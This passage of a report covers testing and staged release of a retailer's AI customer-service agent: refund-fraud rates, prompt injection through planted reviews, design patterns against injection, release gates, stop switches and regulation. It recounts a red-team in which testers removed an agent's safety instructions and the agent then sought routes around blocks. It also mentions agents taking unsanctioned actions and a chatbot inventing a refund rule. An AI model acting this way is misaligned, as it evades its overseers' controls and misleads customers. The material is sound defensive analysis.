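With an attentive approver, the filter prevents 0.16% of 20,000 attempts from succeeding. That is 32 refunds a year, worth 1,280 euros. If the retailer has a million chats a year and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, it turns away 10,000 honest customers. Running the filter on every chat is worthwhile only if turning away an honest customer costs the retailer less than 13 cents. If the filter checks only the 100,000 honest refund requests, it blocks 1,000 people, and the break-even cost rises to 1.28 euros per person. Sending flagged requests to staff instead of refusing them would lower the cost further.

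Combined layers can also refuse harmless requests that each layer accepts on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers on 100 harmless requests. When each layer ran alone, at least one of them refused 60 of the requests. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had refused. The requests deliberately resembled harmful ones, so ordinary customers would be refused less often, but the retailer should still test the full stack on its own honest conversations.

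Manually approving 100,000 honest refund requests a year costs 100,000 euros if each check takes two minutes and staff time costs 30 euros an hour. Adding this approval step to the filter prevents only about 7,700 euros of fraud. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends using rules to block dangerous actions first and then allow low-risk ones, so that people review only the rest. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone.

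The retailer could block refunds to a different card and automatically pay small claims from customers with few earlier refunds. If those rules settle 95% of honest requests, about 14 a day remain for staff, few enough to read properly. The testers then have to attack the automatic route as well, because staff don't review the claims it pays.

### Written instructions as safeguards

In a July 2026 account carried by Mondaq, the law firm ZwillGen reported that its testers gained full control of an unnamed consumer AI assistant's server environment using only the ordinary chat window. The safeguards were written instructions in files that the agent could change. After the testers removed those instructions, the agent became more willing to help plan attacks. When blocked, it looked for other routes on its own. The testers also showed that a message from one user's agent could carry instructions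 meant to hijack another user's agent.

The account is hard to check because ZwillGen, which sells such assessments, did not name the product. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (ZwillGen, 2026), a version revised in August, replaces the story of the single product with patterns across several systems. It still concludes that a safety instruction is not an enforceable boundary if the agent can reinterpret or modify it.

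An instruction in the system prompt does not count as an independent layer in the calculation. An attack that takes over the model also defeats the instruction, so the instruction's miss rate for such attacks is close to 100%. For example, a retailer's system prompt may tell the model never to refund more than 50 euros. That probably prevents some mistakes, but the estimate should count only a refund limit set in the payment system, which the agent must have no permission to change.

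### Tying record lookup to the logged-in customer

The retailer would need about 30,000 campaigns without a successful attack to show that it meets its 0.01% limit for customer records. If the model yields to 2% of attacks, the filter misses 10% and the approver misses 5%, multiplying those rates gives exactly 0.01%. But if the filter missed 60% of the attacks that got past the model, the rate would be 0.06%. Testers would also need thousands of campaigns to get enough attacks past the model and filter to measure how often the approver misses them.

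Removing the agent's access to other customers' records is easier. The software currently runs any lookup the model requests, no matter whose record it names. The retailer changes the lookup tool so that the software takes the customer's identity from the login, adds it to every database query, and ignores any other identity in the model's request. Even an attacker who controlled every word of the model's output would then get only the records of the logged-in account.

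*AI Agents Security*, a developer's post on this "on-behalf-of" approach, presents it as an alternative to making the model behave. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential gives access to a system but does not settle which actions are authorised, so security teams must verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the idea to a furniture retailer's chatbot, which can either ask customers for their credentials before acting or lose all access to other customers' data for the whole session.

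Testers can check the change much as they would any web application. They sign in as one made-up customer and call every tool directly with another customer's order number, name and email address. They also try requests without a login and look for answers left over from an earlier session. Email search needs the same restriction, because restricting some tools does little good if another still holds the old key.

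These checks can block most of the scenario, but some attacks would still work. A thief with a customer's password can read that customer's orders, and a planted review can take effect while its victim is signed in. Suppose a leak of one customer's record costs 2,500 euros. With 200 campaigns a year and a tolerable loss of 10,000 euros, the limit on successful attacks becomes 10,000 / (200 × 2,500), or 2% of campaigns. About 150 test campaigns with no successful attack can demonstrate this. However, if one planted review reached 200 customers, the loss would be 500,000 euros again and the limit would return to 0.01%. The retailer therefore also has to prevent planted reviews from leaking customers' data.

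### Separating untrusted text, sensitive data and outward actions

Private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, the three conditions for data theft in the risk assessment, make up what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, explains that this combination lets an attacker steal data through planted text without the user ever seeing the attack. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

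- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

To follow the rule, the retailer can answer product questions in a separate session that contains no customer data, so an attacker who plants a review cannot get the agent to reveal a customer's address. It can also stop the agent from sending email in sessions with order details, and use software to remove links and images that lead outside the shop. Removing images matters because a browser may load an image automatically, and the image's URL can carry stolen data.

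Meta does not consider the rule sufficient. The rule doesn't cover false statements in the agent's replies or excessive privileges, and a design that follows it can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They propose six patterns, shown here as they might apply to the retailer:

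| Pattern | In the retailer's agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads emails or reviews | Alter the contents of those calls, or attack through the chat |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each review and returns only "positive" or "negative" | Falsify the verdict on that review |
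| Dual LLM | A model without tools processes an email, and the model with tools handles the result without seeing it | Alter the result |
| Code then execute | The model writes a short program, which software then runs on the data | Alter the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the customer's message before the model writes up the results | Influence the choice of lookup |

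Each pattern makes the agent somewhat less useful. If the main model receives only "positive" or "negative", its answers cannot mention that several reviewers found the kettle's handle too hot. A fixed list of actions rules out reasonable requests that nobody anticipated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the action selector and context minimisation for a furniture retailer's chatbot, but they assume that its reference material excludes product reviews. The kettle shop's agent reads reviews, so it needs a further barrier, such as map-reduce or the separate session.

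None of these rules is enough in the refund scenario, where the attacker is the customer. In Meta's example, a public-facing travel assistant asks the user to confirm each booking, but a dishonest customer will confirm his own refund. The retailer's software can check the delivery date, the price and the card, but it can't check whether the kettle in the photo belongs to the customer.

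## Moving from pilot to production

In a pilot, a limited group of users tries the agent on real tasks. Suppose the retailer invites some of its customers to try the agent, and after 5,000 conversations nobody has reported an incident. This is good evidence that the agent is useful and makes few mistakes in ordinary use, but very little evidence that it resists attack, because very few of those customers will have attacked it.

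### What 5,000 quiet conversations show

If one conversation in 1,000 is hostile, the pilot included about five attacks. If none of the five succeeded, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. The 3/n rule would give 60%, but it is only accurate for larger samples. An agent that fails against one attack in five would still resist all five about a third of the time.

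Five is the expected number of attacks, but there could easily have been two or nine, which would put the bound at 78% or 28%. The retailer can't be sure how many there were, because a failed attack can look much like a conversation with a difficult customer.

The retailer expects 20,000 dishonest refund attempts in about a million chats at the returns desk after full release, or 2%. A pilot attracts fewer attackers because the retailer chose the customers and few outsiders have heard of the agent. Even if 2% of the pilot conversations had been attacks, and all hundred had failed, the upper bound on the attack success rate would still be about 3%, three times the limit for refunds. For customer records, the retailer expects 200 campaigns a year, so it would take 150 years to see the 30,000 failed campaigns needed to show that the agent meets a limit of 0.01%.

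The retailer can avoid guessing the number of attacks by treating every conversation as a trial. No incidents in 5,000 conversations means that at most about 0.06% of conversations end in one. At a million chats a year, that allows up to 600 incidents. If all of them were wrongly paid refunds of 40 euros, they would cost 24,000 euros, three times what the business owner tolerates. This bound assumes that later customers will resemble the invited ones and that somebody would have noticed every incident. A refund on a false claim looks like any other refund, so the pilot may have had incidents that nobody complained about.

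A pilot is better at revealing errors that affect honest customers than weaknesses to attack, because nearly every conversation is a chance to see them. A fault that affects one honest conversation in 1,000 has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in the pilot. If the filter wrongly blocks 50 of the 5,000 customers, the retailer knows that the filter's false-alarm rate is between about 0.8% and 1.3%, and can work out what the filter costs. The retailer also learns how often the agent opens product reviews and how long staff take to approve a refund.

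*Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses to a proposal by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, for testing AI in live use. Respondents expected live tests to show how a model performs with existing systems, varied data and real users. Many also warned that every model has weaknesses that tests miss and that adversaries might later exploit. An ordinary pilot won't reveal those weaknesses unless an adversary takes part.

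The retailer can therefore send its own testers into the pilot. A hundred attacks from test accounts would provide far more evidence of resistance than 5,000 customers, and would show whether the live installation behaves like the staging copy. Testers should run attacks that could affect real customers, such as planted reviews, only on the staging copy.

### A release in four stages

At a release gate, the retailer widens the agent's exposure only if the agent meets conditions the retailer wrote down before the pilot. If the retailer wrote them after a popular pilot, it would be tempted to choose ones the agent had already met.

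In TechTarget's *AI agent security*, Randall Hunt of the consultancy Caylent suggests starting an agent with read-only access, then gradually allowing it to make changes, with limits on transactions and human approval. How much freedom it gets should depend on how much damage it could do, whether the damage is reversible and how easily people can observe what it is doing. The retailer's plan follows the same order:

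| | Staff only | Invited customers | 5% of customers | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | No serious penetration-test findings left; fixed attack list run | No success in 150 test campaigns on customer records; stop switch tried out | Upper bound of 1% for refund attacks; acceptable rate of honest errors | Full attack test repeated with the final limits; no stop condition met in four weeks |
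| Permissions | Made-up orders only, no refunds | Customer's own orders; staff issue every refund | Refunds up to 20 euros each and 200 euros a day in total | Refunds up to 50 euros each and 15,000 euros a day in total |
| Monitoring | Testers read every log | Staff read every refund chat and a tenth of the rest | Staff check every paid refund; daily count of suspicious claims | Staff check a random sample of refunds; automatic alerts |
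| Stop condition | Any real customer's data in a reply | Another customer's data in a reply | The same, or three wrongful refunds in four weeks | Another customer's data in a reply, or 110 suspicious claims a day for a week |
| Way back | Agent off | Staff take over the chats | Refund tool off, or agent off | Limits from the previous stage, or agent off |

The agent shouldn't pass the second gate until the retailer has tied record lookup to the login and kept planted reviews away from private data. The test of 150 campaigns is enough only once both protections are in place.

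At the third stage, the retailer expects about 77 dishonest refund attempts in four weeks. If 1% of attempts succeed, which is acceptable, it will see at least one wrongful refund in about half of all four-week periods, so stopping after the first would make little sense. A limit of three would stop such an agent only 4% of the time, but would stop a bad agent, with a true rate of 5%, about three times in four.

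Four weeks with no wrongful refunds would still leave an upper bound of about 4%, and collecting 300 attempts would take 16 weeks, so the last gate depends on the attack tests. The limit of 110 suspicious claims a day comes from the risk assessment and assumes the tests have put the upper bound at 0.5%.

Some false claims will pass as honest ones, so the retailer can ask a random sample of customers to send their broken items back.

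Hunt also recommends monitoring attempted and failed actions, because they can reveal an agent testing its boundaries. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA will extend its incident-reporting rules for financial firms to significant AI failures and near-misses. The retailer can also count rejected refunds and blocked lookups as near-misses, though they won't all come from attackers. TechTarget describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with no attacker involved. Those agents were working on hacking tasks without their usual safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a retailer's agent would take such actions.

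### Stopping the agent and going back

Hunt recommends a switch that shuts everything down. Hiding the chat window isn't enough, because an attacker may be able to send messages straight to the server, as Kaya and colleagues did with chatbot plugins. The switch should also cancel the agent's credentials and hold unsent emails. The retailer should test it on a Saturday night as well as during office hours, because the agent will keep running until someone with permission to use the switch can be found.

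Human staff can easily take over the chats in a pilot, but taking over all the chats in full production is harder. The retailer has about 2,740 chats a day. At five minutes each, they would take nearly 230 hours, or about 30 people a day. If the company has cut its service desk by then, staff can no longer take over. A fallback that needs less staff time is to let the agent keep answering product questions without any tools, while staff handle refunds. At two minutes each, about 330 refund requests a day would take 11 hours.

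Returning to an older model may be impossible. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes a firm that had to redesign its product because the supplier retired the model it used. The retailer tested two models from its shortlist, so it can keep the second as a reserve if it repeats those tests periodically.

### Releasing early under tight limits

The best argument for an early release is that it provides information that no attack test can, such as how many attackers turn up. In four weeks at the third stage, the retailer should see about 77 dishonest refund attempts if its guess of 20,000 a year is right, and 770 if the guess is ten times too low. Staff would notice the difference within days, even if they recognised only half the attempts. Because of the daily cap, the agent could pay out at most 5,600 euros over the four weeks, less than the loss the retailer tolerates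 in a year.

Delaying release also has drawbacks, because customers keep using a slower service and human staff keep paying some false claims. One firm told the FCA that people expect an AI system to be perfect or nearly perfect, even when it already does better than a human reasonably could.

The argument against is that a refund cap limits only refund losses. It doesn't protect customers from having their addresses leaked, which nobody can undo. Limiting the agent to 5% of customers also doesn't keep out 95% of determined attackers. If the website chose at random on each visit, an attacker could reload the page until the agent appeared. Choosing by account, as the website should, prevents this, but someone with 20 accounts still has a 64% chance of getting the agent on at least one of them.

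Attackers can also use the early stage for practice. A refund of 20 euros may not be worth stealing, but a trick that works at that limit will probably still work at 50 euros. A fraudster therefore has a reason to wait, and every week without an incident makes it easier for the project team to argue for higher limits. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance warns in TechTarget that companies that move too fast from a controlled pilot to broad access are "going to have a bad day". In *Complexity of chatbots presents challenges for IT pros*, Adam Marrè, head of security at Arctic Wolf, says that rushing out a chatbot without testing it is one of the biggest mistakes organisations make.

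The case for early release is stronger for refunds, because the retailer can cap the loss and bears it itself. Customers would bear much of the harm from an attack on their records, and the retailer would learn almost nothing from a few weeks without an incident. It should therefore finish the tests on customer records before the first invited customer signs in.

### Who supplies the evidence and who signs

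At each gate, somebody has to decide whether the agent has met the conditions, and somebody has to accept the risk that remains. The retailer divides the work like this:

| Who | Evidence | Power at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Attack results, with bounds and the source of the attacks | Can block if a condition is not met |
| IT | Exact configuration, permission checks, test of the stop switch | Can block if a condition is not met |
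| Lawyers | Legal duties and outcomes that the company must not accept | Can block on personal data |
| Business owner | Cost of each loss, error rates for honest customers | Signs for refunds and promises |
| Managing director | None | Signs for leaks of customer records |
| Model supplier | Results for the exact model version, notice of changes | None |

The person who signs off on the release should control the budget that would pay for any loss. The project manager shouldn't sign, because a delay would count against them, while a leak two years later might not. If the security team blocks a release, the managing director can change a condition, but only in writing and with reasons. Otherwise people could overrule the security team in a meeting and leave no record of who decided.

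The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, shows what happens without such arrangements. According to the National Law Review, some firms released AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to report problems or challenge decisions. Others relied on suppliers' assurances without testing them. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) mentions one of the better examples, a firm with an independent ethics panel that reviews proposed uses before release.

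Personal responsibility can also make people too cautious. A few respondents to the FCA's consultation said that senior managers hesitate to approve AI because they fear personal consequences and don't know which precautions would count as reasonable. Clear numbers make it easier to sign, so the retailer's statement of residual risk might include these lines:

- Refunds: at most 0.5% of attempts succeed. With 20,000 attempts a year, the expected loss is up to 4,000 euros. With 200,000, it is up to 40,000 euros.
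- Customer records: at most 2% of campaigns succeed, and each success exposes one customer. With 200 campaigns a year, the expected loss is up to 10,000 euros.
- Not tested: attacks by staff, and attacks on the model supplier.

The signature covers one configuration and expires after six months, or earlier if the configuration changes.

### Changes that require a new test

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
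|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model | The whole attack set on both versions, and the labelling that measures the judge's errors |
| System prompt | A new sentence about goodwill refunds | The fixed list, the refund and promise scenarios, and the attack-free runs |
| Tool | The agent can change delivery addresses | The inventory, and tests of the new tool together with the old ones |
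| Data source | The agent starts reading messages from social media | Indirect injection through that source |
| Permission | The refund limit rises from 50 to 200 euros | The threshold calculation, direct calls to the tool, and the refund tests |

A permission change can make an agent fail its gate even if the model behaves as before. If a higher refund limit raises the average loss from 40 to 160 euros, the tolerable success rate falls from 1% to 0.25%. An agent with an upper bound of 0.5% would no longer pass.

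Changes to the model are the easiest to miss. Respondents told the FCA that suppliers continuously update some large models and that users cannot see these updates. The retailer should use a fixed version, if the supplier offers one, and ask for notice before the supplier withdraws it. It should also update its monitoring when its systems change, since The Paypers reports that some firms failed to do so.

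ASAPP, which sells AI for customer service, says in Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* that it tracks the attack success rate at each model update and uses Promptfoo to check for more than 50 types of vulnerability. The article is a product announcement and gives no success rates, so it shows that a supplier can run such tests routinely but not how well its agents resist attack.

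Retesting after every edit to the prompt would be expensive, so the retailer can collect small edits and test them once a month. In an emergency, the retailer should be able to reduce a permission without waiting for a gate. The retailer also needs to repeat the tests from time to time even if the agent hasn't changed, because attackers learn new methods.

Repeated tests also give a bad agent more chances to pass. An agent exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing each test by luck. If the team could make a trivial edit after each failure and try again with new attacks, the agent would have a 46% chance of passing at least once in 12 tries. After a failure, the team should have to explain what it fixed, and the next report should include the earlier results.

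### How pilots fare

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents from companies with at least a billion dollars in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Another 33% said theirs was still experimenting or running pilots. At smaller companies, the share scaling up agents was almost unchanged at 22%.

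These figures show how many companies are at each stage, not what happened to individual pilots. They cover internal agents, such as programming assistants, as well as public-facing ones. McKinsey also sells advice on AI projects. About one in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their company's use of AI, and about one in ten said that these costs had limited its use of agents. Tinkoff and colleagues don't give a figure for projects that stopped because of security.

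The research firm Gartner is more pessimistic. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear business value. When Gartner announced the forecast in June 2025, it also named inadequate risk controls as a cause, but didn't say how many cancellations it expected from each.

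The FCA's consultation comes closer to explaining why pilots stall. Many firms said their trials worked technically but went no further, and blamed concerns such as regulatory uncertainty and a shortage of skills. Respondents also found it hard to say when a model was ready, for instance whether 90% accuracy was enough or it needed 95%. Only 15 of the 67 responses came from regulated firms, and many others came from companies that sell AI or advice about it. The summary therefore lists plausible reasons but does not measure how common they are.

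Other surveys of the financial sector count deployments. Legal 500 reports that in a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The surveys covered different firms and may define agents and autonomy differently, and their figures don't show how many pilots failed.

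Security explains some stalled projects, but there is no good estimate of how many. The reasons projects stall also overlap. If a company can't decide how much attack resistance is enough, its pilot may be counted in a survey under "regulatory uncertainty" or "skills".

### Testing schemes run by regulators

The FCA went ahead with its scheme, AI Live Testing, and started working with the first group of firms in October 2025. The FCA (2026) named eight firms in the second group, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. They began testing in April 2026, with technical help from Advai, which specialises in testing AI. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the trials involve real customers under controlled conditions.

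Some of the uses, such as explaining credit scores to consumers and making payments, resemble the retailer's agent. Some respondents wanted the scheme to prioritise work on malicious actors and financial crime. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Even if it includes attack results, they will come from a small group of firms that applied to take part, so they may not represent the whole sector.

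On 22 January 2026, Singapore published a framework for any organisation that uses agents, which the law firm CMS describes as a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the framework covers limits on an agent's powers, points at which a person must approve an action, technical controls such as baseline testing, and users' responsibilities. The retailer's stages and approvals fit this outline. However, the framework needs more detailed guidance on how to test. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, wrote in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that guidelines for testing agents were still in preparation.

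### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor its data protection law sets a maximum attack success rate for a shop's customer-service agent. The AI Act does require providers of systems it classes as high-risk to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, and to protect them from outsiders who try to change their behaviour. High-risk uses include hiring and assessing creditworthiness, but not answering product questions or issuing refunds.

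*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The retailer would need to check again whether these duties apply if it let the agent decide who may pay in instalments. The Act also has a separate requirement that people know when they are talking to an AI system, which the retailer can meet with a notice in the chat window.

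The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is more relevant to the retailer now. Article 32 requires companies to protect personal data in proportion to the risk, and it lists regular security testing as one suitable measure. It doesn't mention prompt injection or prescribe a testing method. But the agent can look up names, addresses and orders, so the retailer would find it hard to justify leaving the agent out of its security tests.

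UK financial firms face closer supervision, although the FCA's October publication creates no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains. In November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects from companies that develop or use agents in financial services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that firms must be able to show that they understand an agent's autonomy, its risks and the controls it needs. They remain responsible even if another company supplies the agent, and the FCA can fine or prosecute those that break existing rules.

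A retailer of household goods is normally outside the FCA's remit, but that could change if it sold in the UK and gave its agent a new tool. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, notes that firms whose agents arrange borrowing or move money must identify which of those activities need authorisation. The retailer should therefore involve its lawyers as well as its testers when it adds a tool.

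A company can also be liable even if it broke no duty to test, as Air Canada was when its chatbot invented a refund rule. If customer data leaks, the dated test results and signed statement of residual risk would help the retailer show what it did to prevent the leak.
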